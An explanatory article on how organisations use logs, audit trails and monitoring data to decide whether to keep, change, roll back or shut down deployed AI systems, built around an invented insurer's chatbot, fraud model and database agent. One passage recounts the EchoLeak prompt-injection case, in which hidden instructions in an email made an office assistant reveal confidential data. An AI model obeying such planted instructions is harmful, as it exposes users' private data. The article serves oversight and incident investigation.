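# Using logs and monitoring data to decide whether to keep, change or shut down a deployed AI system

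## The decision and the records behind it

An organisation that deploys an AI system, such as a credit-scoring model, a chatbot, a software agent or a driverless car, collects records about it for as long as it runs. Engineers call this monitoring. The organisation must use these records to decide whether to leave the system running, change it, pause it or retire it. It may have to make this decision at a yearly review or within hours.

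Suppose an insurer has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about claims. The insurer is the operator, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It bought the chatbot from the developer, the software company that built it. (EU law calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer", and uses "operator" for every party in the supply chain.) At noon on a Tuesday, the head of customer service sees that complaints since Monday morning are three times the usual number. Several customers write that the chatbot gave them a wrong deadline for filing a claim. The technical team's dashboard looks normal. It shows that the chatbot is online and replies within two seconds, and that almost no requests end in an error. The chatbot will take another thousand questions overnight with no staff on duty, so the insurer must decide by evening whether to keep it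 running, change it or shut it down.

The normal dashboard is weak evidence that the chatbot is working well. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. For example, a wrong deadline in a well-formed sentence does not register as an error. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a medical review, warns that a system may remain accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital, one generation of devices or one group of patients. Similarly, if the chatbot misleads only customers with flood claims, its overall accuracy hardly changes. The complaints don't prove much on their own either, because a weekend storm could have tripled the number of people asking questions.

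### The possible responses

The head of customer service has other choices besides leaving the system on or turning it off. The table lists the choices by how much of the service each one ends.

| Response | For the chatbot | Cost | How easily the operator can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Leave it as it is | Nothing by itself; if the fault is real, more wrong answers | At once, but customers have already acted on the answers |
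| Watch more closely | Read a sample of conversations every hour | Staff time, and some of the customers' privacy | At once |
| Restrict to some uses or users | Block questions about deadlines, or serve only some customers | Staff must take over the blocked questions | In minutes, if a setting controls it |
| Modify | Correct a source document, rewrite the instructions, retrain the model | From minutes to months of work, and the risk of a new fault | Easily, if the old version still exists |
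| Roll back (return to an earlier version) | Bring back last week's version | Every improvement since then, security fixes included | Quickly, if the newer version is still at hand |
| Suspend (stop for a time, with the option of resuming) | Take it offline and send customers to staff | The whole workload moves to the fallback, meaning whatever does the work without the AI system | In hours or days, while contracts and connections remain in place |
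| Decommission (end use for good) | Dismantle its connections, access rights and data flows | A replacement, and the work of moving to it | Hardly; resuming means deploying a system afresh |

Many of the options fall between keeping a system unchanged and shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out five groups of responses for developers of the most capable models: limits on users, on how often they may use the model, on its features and on its purposes, and shutdown. A developer can combine the limits. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company discovers large-scale misuse and caps the number of prompts per hour, but exempts safety-critical customers it has approved beforehand. It lifts the cap some months later. For health care, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends a similar range (review,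 recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw) and ties the choice to the level of risk.

Rolling back often costs less than modifying, and a year-long suspension can cost more than retirement, so the order of the steps in the table is not a ranking by cost. An operator may also be unable to take some steps alone. The insurer can block a topic or take the chatbot offline, but it probably needs the developer to retrain the model or restore an old version.

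How disruptive a shutdown is depends mostly on what else relies on the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, too soon, as O'Brien and colleagues note, for much to depend on either. Once other businesses have built on a model, a shutdown can break their products, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls shutdown a relatively extreme step for the same reason. Retirement can still be a routine outcome of monitoring. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, an account from a large US health system, describes committees that keep reviewing each AI tool after its introduction and have replaced some tools with better versions and removed others.

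Blocking deadline questions overnight does the insurer little harm, and staff can lift the block in the morning, but a customer who misses a deadline may lose the claim for good.

### Logs, monitoring data and tests

A log is a time-stamped record that a system automatically writes of a single event, such as an input, an output, an error or a correction by a human. An entry from a customer-service chatbot might contain a customer's question, the answer, the model version and the time. Monitoring data are measurements that an organisation gathers about a running system over time. Some come from the logs, such as the error rate, and others come from outside, such as audits, incident reports and complaint counts.

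The insurer needs both the count and the logs. The count suggests that something has changed, but someone has to read the log entries to learn what the chatbot told the people who complained. Monitoring data also tend to measure a stand-in for what matters. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late or never, as Naveed and colleagues observe, so teams fall back on response times, shifts in the statistics of the inputs, or scores that another AI model assigns. These figures are better for detecting a change than for judging whether it does harm.

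The developer or operator will usually have tested the system on prepared questions before release. The scores provide a baseline for judging its current performance, but they cannot replace records of real use. The most obvious reason is that what people do with the system differs from what the prepared questions test.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, compared how language models performed alone with how people performed when using them. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess at home. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever it normally would, mostly web search. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control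 group. This was partly because people left out information the model needed, as happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted the failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The study was itself a test with real people, so it is evidence against relying on prepared questions more than against testing in general.

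A second difficulty is that the same input can give different outputs. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, but setting the randomness to zero does not make a commercial service repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, explains why:

1. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
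2. The batch size affects the order in which the processor adds up long lists of numbers.
3. Computers round as they add, so the order changes the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.
4. A tiny difference can tip the choice of one word, and the rest of the text then takes another course.

According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company behind the paper ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard software and got 80 different texts. After the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

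How much this matters in practice varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), by contrast, GPT-5 did the same task three times with a success rate close to 96% each time, yet for 10 of the 43 items the number of valid results differed between runs. An average can therefore stay steady while individual cases change, and a complaint is about an individual case. If the insurer's staff re-enter Monday's question on Tuesday and get the right deadline, they learn very little about Monday's answer and still need the log.

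The system may also have changed since the test. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that cloud providers sometimes put a new version behind an unchanged model name, in which case earlier test results describe a model that is no longer running. OpenAI attaches a version fingerprint to its responses to help customers track such changes, but it only helps customers who store it.

### Who holds which records

When an organization buys an AI system, the records are split between at least two parties. The developer usually has the version history and the results of its own tests. If the system runs on the developer's servers, it also has the requests and responses until it deletes them. The operator has the complaints, the corrections its staff made, the documents it supplied to the system and some knowledge of what customers did next. Often a third party is involved because the developer rents a language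 model from a larger company.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information into three kinds: how businesses have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what effects and incidents follow. No single party has all of this information. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), developers and operators each monitor with the data they can access, but good monitoring also needs reports from users, auditors and researchers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an upstream supplier may keep patching or retraining a model while the operator runs it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) asks both developers and operators to keep a change log for every new model version, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

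A buyer does well to settle in the contract who is accountable for collecting and analysing logs, because a supplier first asked about this on the day of a decision may not answer in time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the division of this accountability in its list of questions for companies that screen job applicants with AI in the EU.

### Six kinds of monitoring

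*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), is the broadest recent survey of the practice. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. (The document gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Its staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then grouped points from the workshops and papers into themes, which led to six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply these categories to the insurer.

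| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of deadlines that match the policy text |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Response time and hours offline |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | How often customers give up and ask for a person |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's details |
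| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Whether it tells customers that they are talking to a machine |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether fewer people pursue valid claims since its arrival |

The insurer's dashboard covers only the operational row. The complaints fall under functionality and human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop attendees said than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

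Those who hold records often do not share them, and the document also lists reasons for this. Attendees said that incentives to report incidents are lacking. Pratt and Tanjaya, quoted by Rao and colleagues, add that activity logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot lawfully share without consent. NIST's announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, presents the document mainly as a collection of such challenges and of experts' views. The document is not a manual and gives operators no thresholds.

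One of the gaps it documents is the insurer's problem. Attendees said they lacked guidance on how to report and respond to incidents, and one found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The quotation comes from notes because nobody recorded the workshops, and NIST did not count how many organisations have no plan. Naveed and colleagues found a similar gap in the literature, with many automated tools for detecting problems and raising alerts but far fewer for diagnosing or fixing them. Most of the automated responses in their sources either blocked unacceptable outputs or retrained the model. Evidence that the tools work is also limited. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation and nine reported an evaluation in live use.

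### What failed, and who answers for it

Some attendees at the NIST workshops asked who can act when monitoring turns up a problem, and who is responsible for fixing it. Under pressure, people easily confuse these questions with the question of what caused the problem. Suppose the developer released a new version on Sunday night, and it reads 04/03 in the insurer's policy document as 3 April instead of 4 March. The insurer had never written its dates out in words, and a supervisor who saw the first complaint on Monday did nothing about it. The insurer may well be able to find out from the logs what failed. To decide who is responsible, it has to look beyond the logs at what each party had promised, what each could have known and what the law required of each.

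*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, warns against placing responsibility solely on the component that produced the final visible error, since hardware, integration, supervision and management decisions may all have contributed. It proposes first stabilising the situation and protecting people, then preserving the evidence, and only then looking for causes. The head of customer service can therefore block deadline questions at six o'clock before knowing what failed or who is responsible, provided nobody deletes Monday's logs.

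## What to record before anything goes wrong

The insurer can preserve and learn from only what the chatbot was set up to record on Monday. An ordinary web server log would show that a customer sent a request at 10:14 and received a reply without a server error, but not the deadline stated in the reply.

The safest way to choose the fields is to start from the questions people will ask after a complaint: what the customer asked, what the system answered, what material it had to work with, which version was running, who had approved that version, and what happened to the customer afterwards. Each question needs at least one field. If an organisation is unsure whether a field will be useful, recording it is safer, because it can drop the field later but cannot recover data it never recorded.

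### Predictive models

Suppose the insurer also has a model that gives every claim a fraud score between 0 and 1 and sends claims that score above 0.8 to an investigator. For each claim, the insurer needs to record the input, the score, the output (investigate or pay), the model version, what staff did, and the eventual outcome.

The recorded input has to contain the values the model received. The customer's file is a poor substitute because staff keep updating it, so an address from May may not be the one the model had in March. The score needs its own field because the output doesn't show how close the case was to the threshold. With the scores, the insurer can work out how many more claims a threshold of 0.7 would have sent to investigators last month. The recorded version has to cover the model, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs, since a change to any of them can change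 who gets investigated.

The outcome is often recorded months later in another department's database, so each log entry needs a claim number to link it to the outcome. The insurer should also record when nobody investigated a claim. Otherwise unchecked claims look the same as those an investigator cleared, and the model seems more accurate than anyone has verified. Guidance on the EU AI Act from the aai-institute has a similar list (inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes) and adds an entry for each time performance breaches a set limit.

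### Chatbots and agents

Besides the customer's question, most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before every conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recounts how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log of only the questions and answers would have included the odd replies but not the new instruction behind them.

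Many chatbots also look up passages in documents and add them to the input. The insurer's log should contain the passage itself, or at least identify the document's version. If the log records only the file name and someone later corrects the policy document, investigators will find the corrected text instead of the passage the chatbot used.

Recording the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, helps anyone who wants to run the question again. The log must also include the answer, because the same settings can produce a different answer the next time. It may need both the model's original answer and the version the customer received, because filtering software can alter the original. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every component for this reason.

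An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through other software, called its tools, such as a browser, a database or an email account. The log should include every tool call, even failed attempts, with its exact parameters and result. It should also include the agent's permissions and any approvals people gave. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds to this list how the agent got access (with the user's password, the developer's, or an account it created itself) and the state of the tool before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent's own log may lack some of this. For example, an agent that works in a browser leaves a series of screenshots, which may not show whether the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

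One request can lead to dozens of steps, and some agents start other agents to do part of the work. All log entries for a task therefore need the same task number, so that someone can assemble them into a trace, a linked record of the task from request to result.

The company that runs a tool the agent uses may keep its own log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, expect the operator's log to be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider's log for understanding the effects of the tool itself. An investigator with both logs can also check one against the other.

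### An agent deletes a customer's record

An insurer uses an agent to tidy its customer database. On 3 March an employee asks it to remove the duplicate entry for Thomas Berg. The database holds two entries with that name and the same address, and the agent deletes the older one. They belong to a father and son. On 20 April the father phones about a claim, and the insurer cannot find his entry.

| Field | Question it answers | What stays open without it |
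|---|---|---|
| The employee's request, word for word | What did the employee ask for? | Whether the employee or the agent picked the wrong man |
| System prompt | What standing rules did the agent have about deleting? | Whether a rule such as "keep the newest entry" led to the choice |
| Search results | What information did the agent have about the two men? | Whether it included their dates of birth |
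| The agent's written reasoning | What grounds did the agent give? | Whether it passed over the dates of birth or mentioned and dismissed them |
| Tool call, with parameters | Which entry did the agent tell the database to delete? | Whether the error arose in the agent or in the database |
| Tool result | What did the database do, and did it return a warning? | Whether the agent carried on after a warning |
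| Credentials and permissions | Whose access did the agent use, and what did it allow? | Whether the insurer ever meant the agent to be able to delete |
| Approval, with the text shown | Who confirmed the deletion, and on what information? | Whether a person had a fair chance to catch the error |
| The entry before deletion | What did the insurer lose? | What to restore |
| Version of the model and its software | What was running on 3 March? | Which other deletions need checking |
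| Time and task number | Which log entries belong together? | Whether the deletion came from this request at all |

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. A backup may contain the deleted entry, and the employee may remember roughly what the request was. The search results are harder to recover because the database has changed since March. A name and a time prove little about an approval if the screen showed only "Delete record 48213?", so the approval field has to include the text the approver saw.

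Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that this text does not always match how the model reached its action. If the agent wrote that the two entries were "clearly the same person", the investigator can use that as a lead, but not as proof of why the agent acted.

### Which records reveal which causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a general way to match records to causes, which it sorts into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

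System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). A standing rule to delete the older of two duplicates would be a system factor. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use: the task, the tools and the information available. If the database search left out dates of birth, that was a contextual factor. Cognitive errors are visible failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, such as overlooking dates of birth that were in the search results. The term implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind like a person's. A single incident can involve all three, because flaws in the system or the context give rise to cognitive errors.

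The paper also sorts the information into three kinds. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the agent and its components. System documentation and access includes manuals, change logs, code and the ability to rerun the same version. Tool information covers what each tool can do, its version, its state and its errors. The table summarizes how the paper matches records to causes.

| Kind of information | Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
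|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt; scaffolding logs | Yes | | |
| | User's requests; outside information | | Yes | |
| | Reasoning, responses, actions, timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs, code | Yes | | |
| | Settings, and access for running the agent again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | All records about tools | | Yes | |

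An operator that keeps requests and tool records but discards the agent's reasoning and actions can study the circumstances of a failure, but not how the agent handled them. Reasoning is also among the records that developers are least willing to share.

EchoLeak, the paper's main worked case, shows what happens without such records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. The paper could conclude from public reports that Copilot's scaffolding had neither filtered the malicious input nor caught the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures may need different fixes, and telling them apart would require the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's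 reasoning.

The framework borrows from methods for investigating accidents in fields such as aviation. It can serve as a checklist of what to record, but nobody has yet shown that investigators who use it find the causes of agent failures more often, so the list may be incomplete.

### Records of the organisation's own acts

Many changes in a system's behaviour happen because people install a new version, edit a prompt or open the service to more customers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* points out that records of these actions are often scattered across software tools, configuration files and email threads, and that engineering tools often don't record who approved a change. The paper proposes a single chronological record, called an audit trail, for technical changes and human decisions.

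Software records technical events, such as a finished evaluation, a new deployment, a changed setting or a rollback. People write approvals, which allow something to go ahead; waivers, which permit an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose; and attestations, in which someone vouches for a statement, such as that a licence covers the training data. Each entry written by a person names whoever is responsible and gives the reasons, the scope, any conditions and links to the evidence. An organisation can also require entries to be made in a set order, so that a high-risk system needs an approval entry before it is deployed.

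The entry for each evaluation result should include the score, what the evaluators tested, the data they used, and the limits they knew of when they signed it off. If nobody tested the insurer's chatbot on documents with dates like 04/03, a score of 97% is no reason to doubt Monday's complaints.

The paper illustrates the benefit of an audit trail with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint reaches the risk team months later. The team needs to know which version the customer used, which prompts and settings were active, whether the customer was in a limited trial, and who authorised any emergency fixes. With an audit trail, it can filter the entries by deployment and date. It still has to read conversations and interview staff to find out why the chatbot gave the advice, because a sequence of events does not establish a cause. In the insurer's case,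 complaints on Monday after a new version on Sunday could come from a fault in that version or from the weekend storm.

The trail should also show when someone noticed an incident, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided, even if they decided to leave the system running. If the supervisor who saw Monday's first complaint had written down a reason for waiting, the insurer could later judge the reason as well as the delay.

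The paper includes a small open-source program that adds such entries to common AI software with a few lines of code, to show that the idea is practical. It is fairly clear that an audit trail is feasible, but still unknown whether it changes how people in an organisation behave. The paper leaves that question to future field experiments.

### Protecting records from alteration

People who fear blame have a reason to edit the records, and an agent with broad permissions may be able to overwrite them by accident. The audit-trail program guards against this with a hash chain, which works as follows:

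1. A hash function (here SHA-256) turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint.
2. The program computes the fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint together: h₃ = SHA-256(entry 3 + h₂).
3. If someone later edits entry 3, it no longer matches h₃. Replacing h₃ breaks the match at entry 4, and so on to the end.
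4. An auditor recomputes the whole chain and finds the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole file can still tamper with it undetected, either by editing an entry and recomputing every later fingerprint or by deleting the last entries, which leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. Regularly giving the latest fingerprint to someone outside the team guards against both. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests external timestamping services, digital signatures and storage that allows additions but not changes. None of these measures can reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false when written.

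Fingerprints also help when different companies hold the records. A supplier that will not share its raw logs can publish a signed reference to a log entry, with the model version and the fingerprints of the relevant files. If the supplier hands over the files during an investigation, the operator can check that they match the published fingerprints. This works only if the supplier agrees to it beforehand and both companies use the same identifiers for versions and deployments.

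### Cost, sampling and privacy

A busy system can produce millions of log entries, which take space to store and can take weeks to retrieve and process. In The New York Times's copyright suit against it, OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million ChatGPT conversations and about 36 weeks for 120 million, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI said it had to fetch the data from an offline system and process it by hand. It had an interest in making the work sound slow, but an organisation that must decide within hours should still test how quickly it can search its own logs.

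Keeping a random sample is cheaper and works well for estimating how common a problem is, but it is unreliable for finding individual cases. If the insurer keeps 1% of conversations and the chatbot gives 50 customers a wrong deadline, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The two sides in the Times case also disagreed about sampling. OpenAI cited a computer scientist who considered 20 million conversations a statistically valid sample, while the Times wanted all 120 million to show systematic violations and changes over time.

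A sensible compromise is to keep every entry for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, along with every error, complaint and human override, and to sample the rest. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that logs could record only actions above a certain level of significance. But a routine answer may turn out to be important after the system has discarded the record of it. Keeping everything for a short period and thinning it out later reduces this risk.

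Privacy is a reason to keep less. Conversations with an insurer contain illnesses, addresses and bank details, and a thief could steal any stored copy. The logs also show how often each employee overrides the system, which a manager could use to monitor staff. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends recording metadata (such as the time and version) rather than full text where possible, and using fingerprints or redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with tighter access. But the insurer could not use a fingerprint alone to find out which deadline the chatbot gave, only to check whether the text in a customer's screenshot exactly matched the original answer.

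Restricting access to the text preserves more information than deleting it. Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of access (totals, records without names, and identifiable records) and propose giving investigators only the least detailed level that serves their purpose. The insurer's weekly report needs only totals, while whoever handles the Berg complaint needs the full trace.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers "zero data retention", which means the supplier does not by default store what the customer sends or receives. An operator with such a contract has to keep its own log, or there will be no record of the conversation.

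### How long to keep the logs

In 2025 Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs it. It also suggests a longer initial period for agents that handle money or accounts. The initial period has to be longer than the usual time between an error and its discovery. Mr Berg phoned 48 days after the deletion, so a 30-day limit would have erased the trace before anyone knew to look for it.

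The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the developer and the operator. The rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

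The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Developers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that where people and AI share the work, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12, because many failures lie in how people delegate, oversee and correct. The Berg approval illustrates this kind of failure well. The legal claim is less certain, since Article 12 refers to events relevant to risk and monitoring, and requires the names of the people who check results only for biometric systems.

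Developers (Article 19) and operators (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments left both rules unchanged.

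The duty to keep logs covers only those the organisation controls, so an operator whose supplier holds all the logs may have little to keep. Six months of logs may also be too little where errors surface slowly, as they can in hiring or lending. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrives after two years might learn how a system was built, but the logs showing what it did to a particular applicant might be gone.

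A court can override an organisation's own schedule for deleting logs. On 13 May 2025, the federal court hearing the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", as quoted in OpenAI's objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order required it to keep them for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for businesses that used its models through the standard API. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention.

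OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its privacy promises. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. But Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that a court order of 9 October left the logs it had already saved accessible. OpenAI also still had to keep data on accounts that the Times had flagged.

The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). The sample predates the preservation order, so the plaintiffs could demand logs that OpenAI already had. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding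 Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press, 2026).

If the insurer's supplier had used an OpenAI model through the standard API in the summer of 2025, OpenAI would have been legally required to keep the customers' conversations, even past the deletion date the insurer had promised. An operator should therefore tell customers that their records may be kept longer if the law requires it. It should also be able to stop the automatic deletion of particular records on the day it receives a court order or a serious complaint.

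## Telling a real decline from noise

With its logs in order, the insurer can check the chatbot's answers instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose a supervisor reads 200 randomly chosen answers every Friday and compares each with the policy documents. Over five weeks the supervisor finds 12, 14, 13, 15 and 14 wrong answers, a total of 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true error rate is probably between 5.2% and 8.4%. Whether the chatbot has got worse depends on what the insurer compares this rate with.

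### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is the level of performance that an organisation compares its current performance with. The insurer could use at least three baselines, and with the invented error rates below, they lead to three different conclusions about the same 68 errors.

| Baseline | Its error rate | Verdict on 6.8% | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot at launch | 4% | Worse | Whether to look for a fault |
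| The previous version | 9% | Better | Whether to roll back |
| The staff who used to answer | 7% | About the same | Whether to suspend the chatbot and send customers to staff |

All three verdicts are correct. An insurer that looks only at the launch figure might roll back to a version that gets more answers wrong. One that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline, because five updates that each add half a percentage point raise the error rate from 4% to 6.5%, even though no single increase looks alarming.

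The comparison with staff is usually the hardest to make, since few organisations measured their staff's errors before they bought the system. If the chatbot passes difficult questions on to staff, their error rate will rise because they no longer get the easy ones, so a fair test gives the chatbot and the staff the same questions.

The baseline is also an estimate. If the launch test covered 200 questions and found eight errors, the true error rate at launch could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 7.7%, so a later rate of 6.8% would not prove a decline. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) treats uncertainty about the baseline as one of two main difficulties in monitoring medical models, and proposes a method that keeps re-estimating the starting performance. Many organisations have not reached that stage. Attendees at the NIST workshops listed baselines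 and thresholds among the gaps in current practice, and Rao and colleagues record one attendee asking, "Were performance baselines established?"

### What can change after launch

Drift is a change in the data after deployment, and it comes in several kinds. For the insurer's fraud model, X stands for the inputs (the details of a claim), Y for the correct answer (fraud or not), and P for how often something occurs.

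| Change | In symbols | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | P(X) | More claims come from young drivers | Perhaps none, if the model judges young drivers equally well |
| Changed frequency of outcomes | P(Y) | Fraud falls from 1% of claims to 0.5% | A larger share of its flags are wrong |
| Changed relation between the two | P(Y given X) | Fraudsters switch to small claims, which used to be honest | What it learned is out of date |
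| Corrupted data | The recorded X is false | A software update sends amounts in cents instead of euros | Wrong scores until someone repairs the feed |

A model can look worse because the frequency of an outcome has changed, even if the model is as accurate as before on each type of case. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Among 10,000 claims with 100 frauds, it flags 80 frauds and 198 honest claims, so 29% of its flags are right. If the number of frauds halves, it flags 40 frauds and 199 honest claims, and the share drops to 17%. A manager who watches only that share would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

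Corrupted data can produce the same alarm as a change in the world. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop. Its monitor detects a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. The engineer should wait if a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how young customers behave, and repair the data if someone has changed its format without telling anyone. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs records from outside the model, such as the marketing calendar and the data pipeline's error logs. A change that starts within minutes of a software update suggests corruption, as do impossible values such as a negative age.

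According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Roschewitz and colleagues showed that correcting a model for the wrong kind of drift can make its predicted probabilities less accurate. This can happen when engineers mistake a change in the inputs for a change in how common the disease is.

Real decline is common enough to be worth checking for. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance fell over time in 91% of them. According to the review, this figure should not be read as the share of deployed tools that will decline.

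### Waiting for the right answers

The supervisor can check a chatbot's answer against the policy on the same day, but for many predictive models nobody can know the right answer until much later. This wait for the correct answer, or "label", is called label delay. It is 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). If a new pattern of fraud appears and outcomes take 90 days, a fraud model that scores 1,000 claims a week will have scored almost 13,000 claims before the first outcomes under the new pattern arrive.

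Better statistics do not shorten the wait for late labels. *What Changed?* (2026) measured how long a detector took to find a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It took 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 cases late, so the label delay added directly to the detection time. Late labels did not slow the detection of changes in the inputs alone, which requires no labels.

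Late outcomes also distort the figures already collected. Three months after a batch of loans is issued, only the earliest defaults are on record, so newer loans look safer than older ones. Comparing batches at the same age avoids this. For example, January's and March's loans can each be measured 90 days after they were issued.

### Alarms that do without the right answers

Because labels come late, most drift detectors monitor only the inputs or the outputs. Their alarms are weak evidence of harm, since inputs can change without making the system worse. They can also miss a real decline if the inputs stay the same. For example, if fraudsters start to file claims that look exactly like last year's honest ones, the claims as a group look normal.

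*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) produced such a failure in a simulation of predicting mental-health outcomes. The share of correct alerts fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. An alarm based on labels lagged by several steps when the labels came a week late, and never went off when they came a month late. It had little time to go off in the second case because the simulation covered only about 33 days, but a real operator would also have had no reliable warning during that month.

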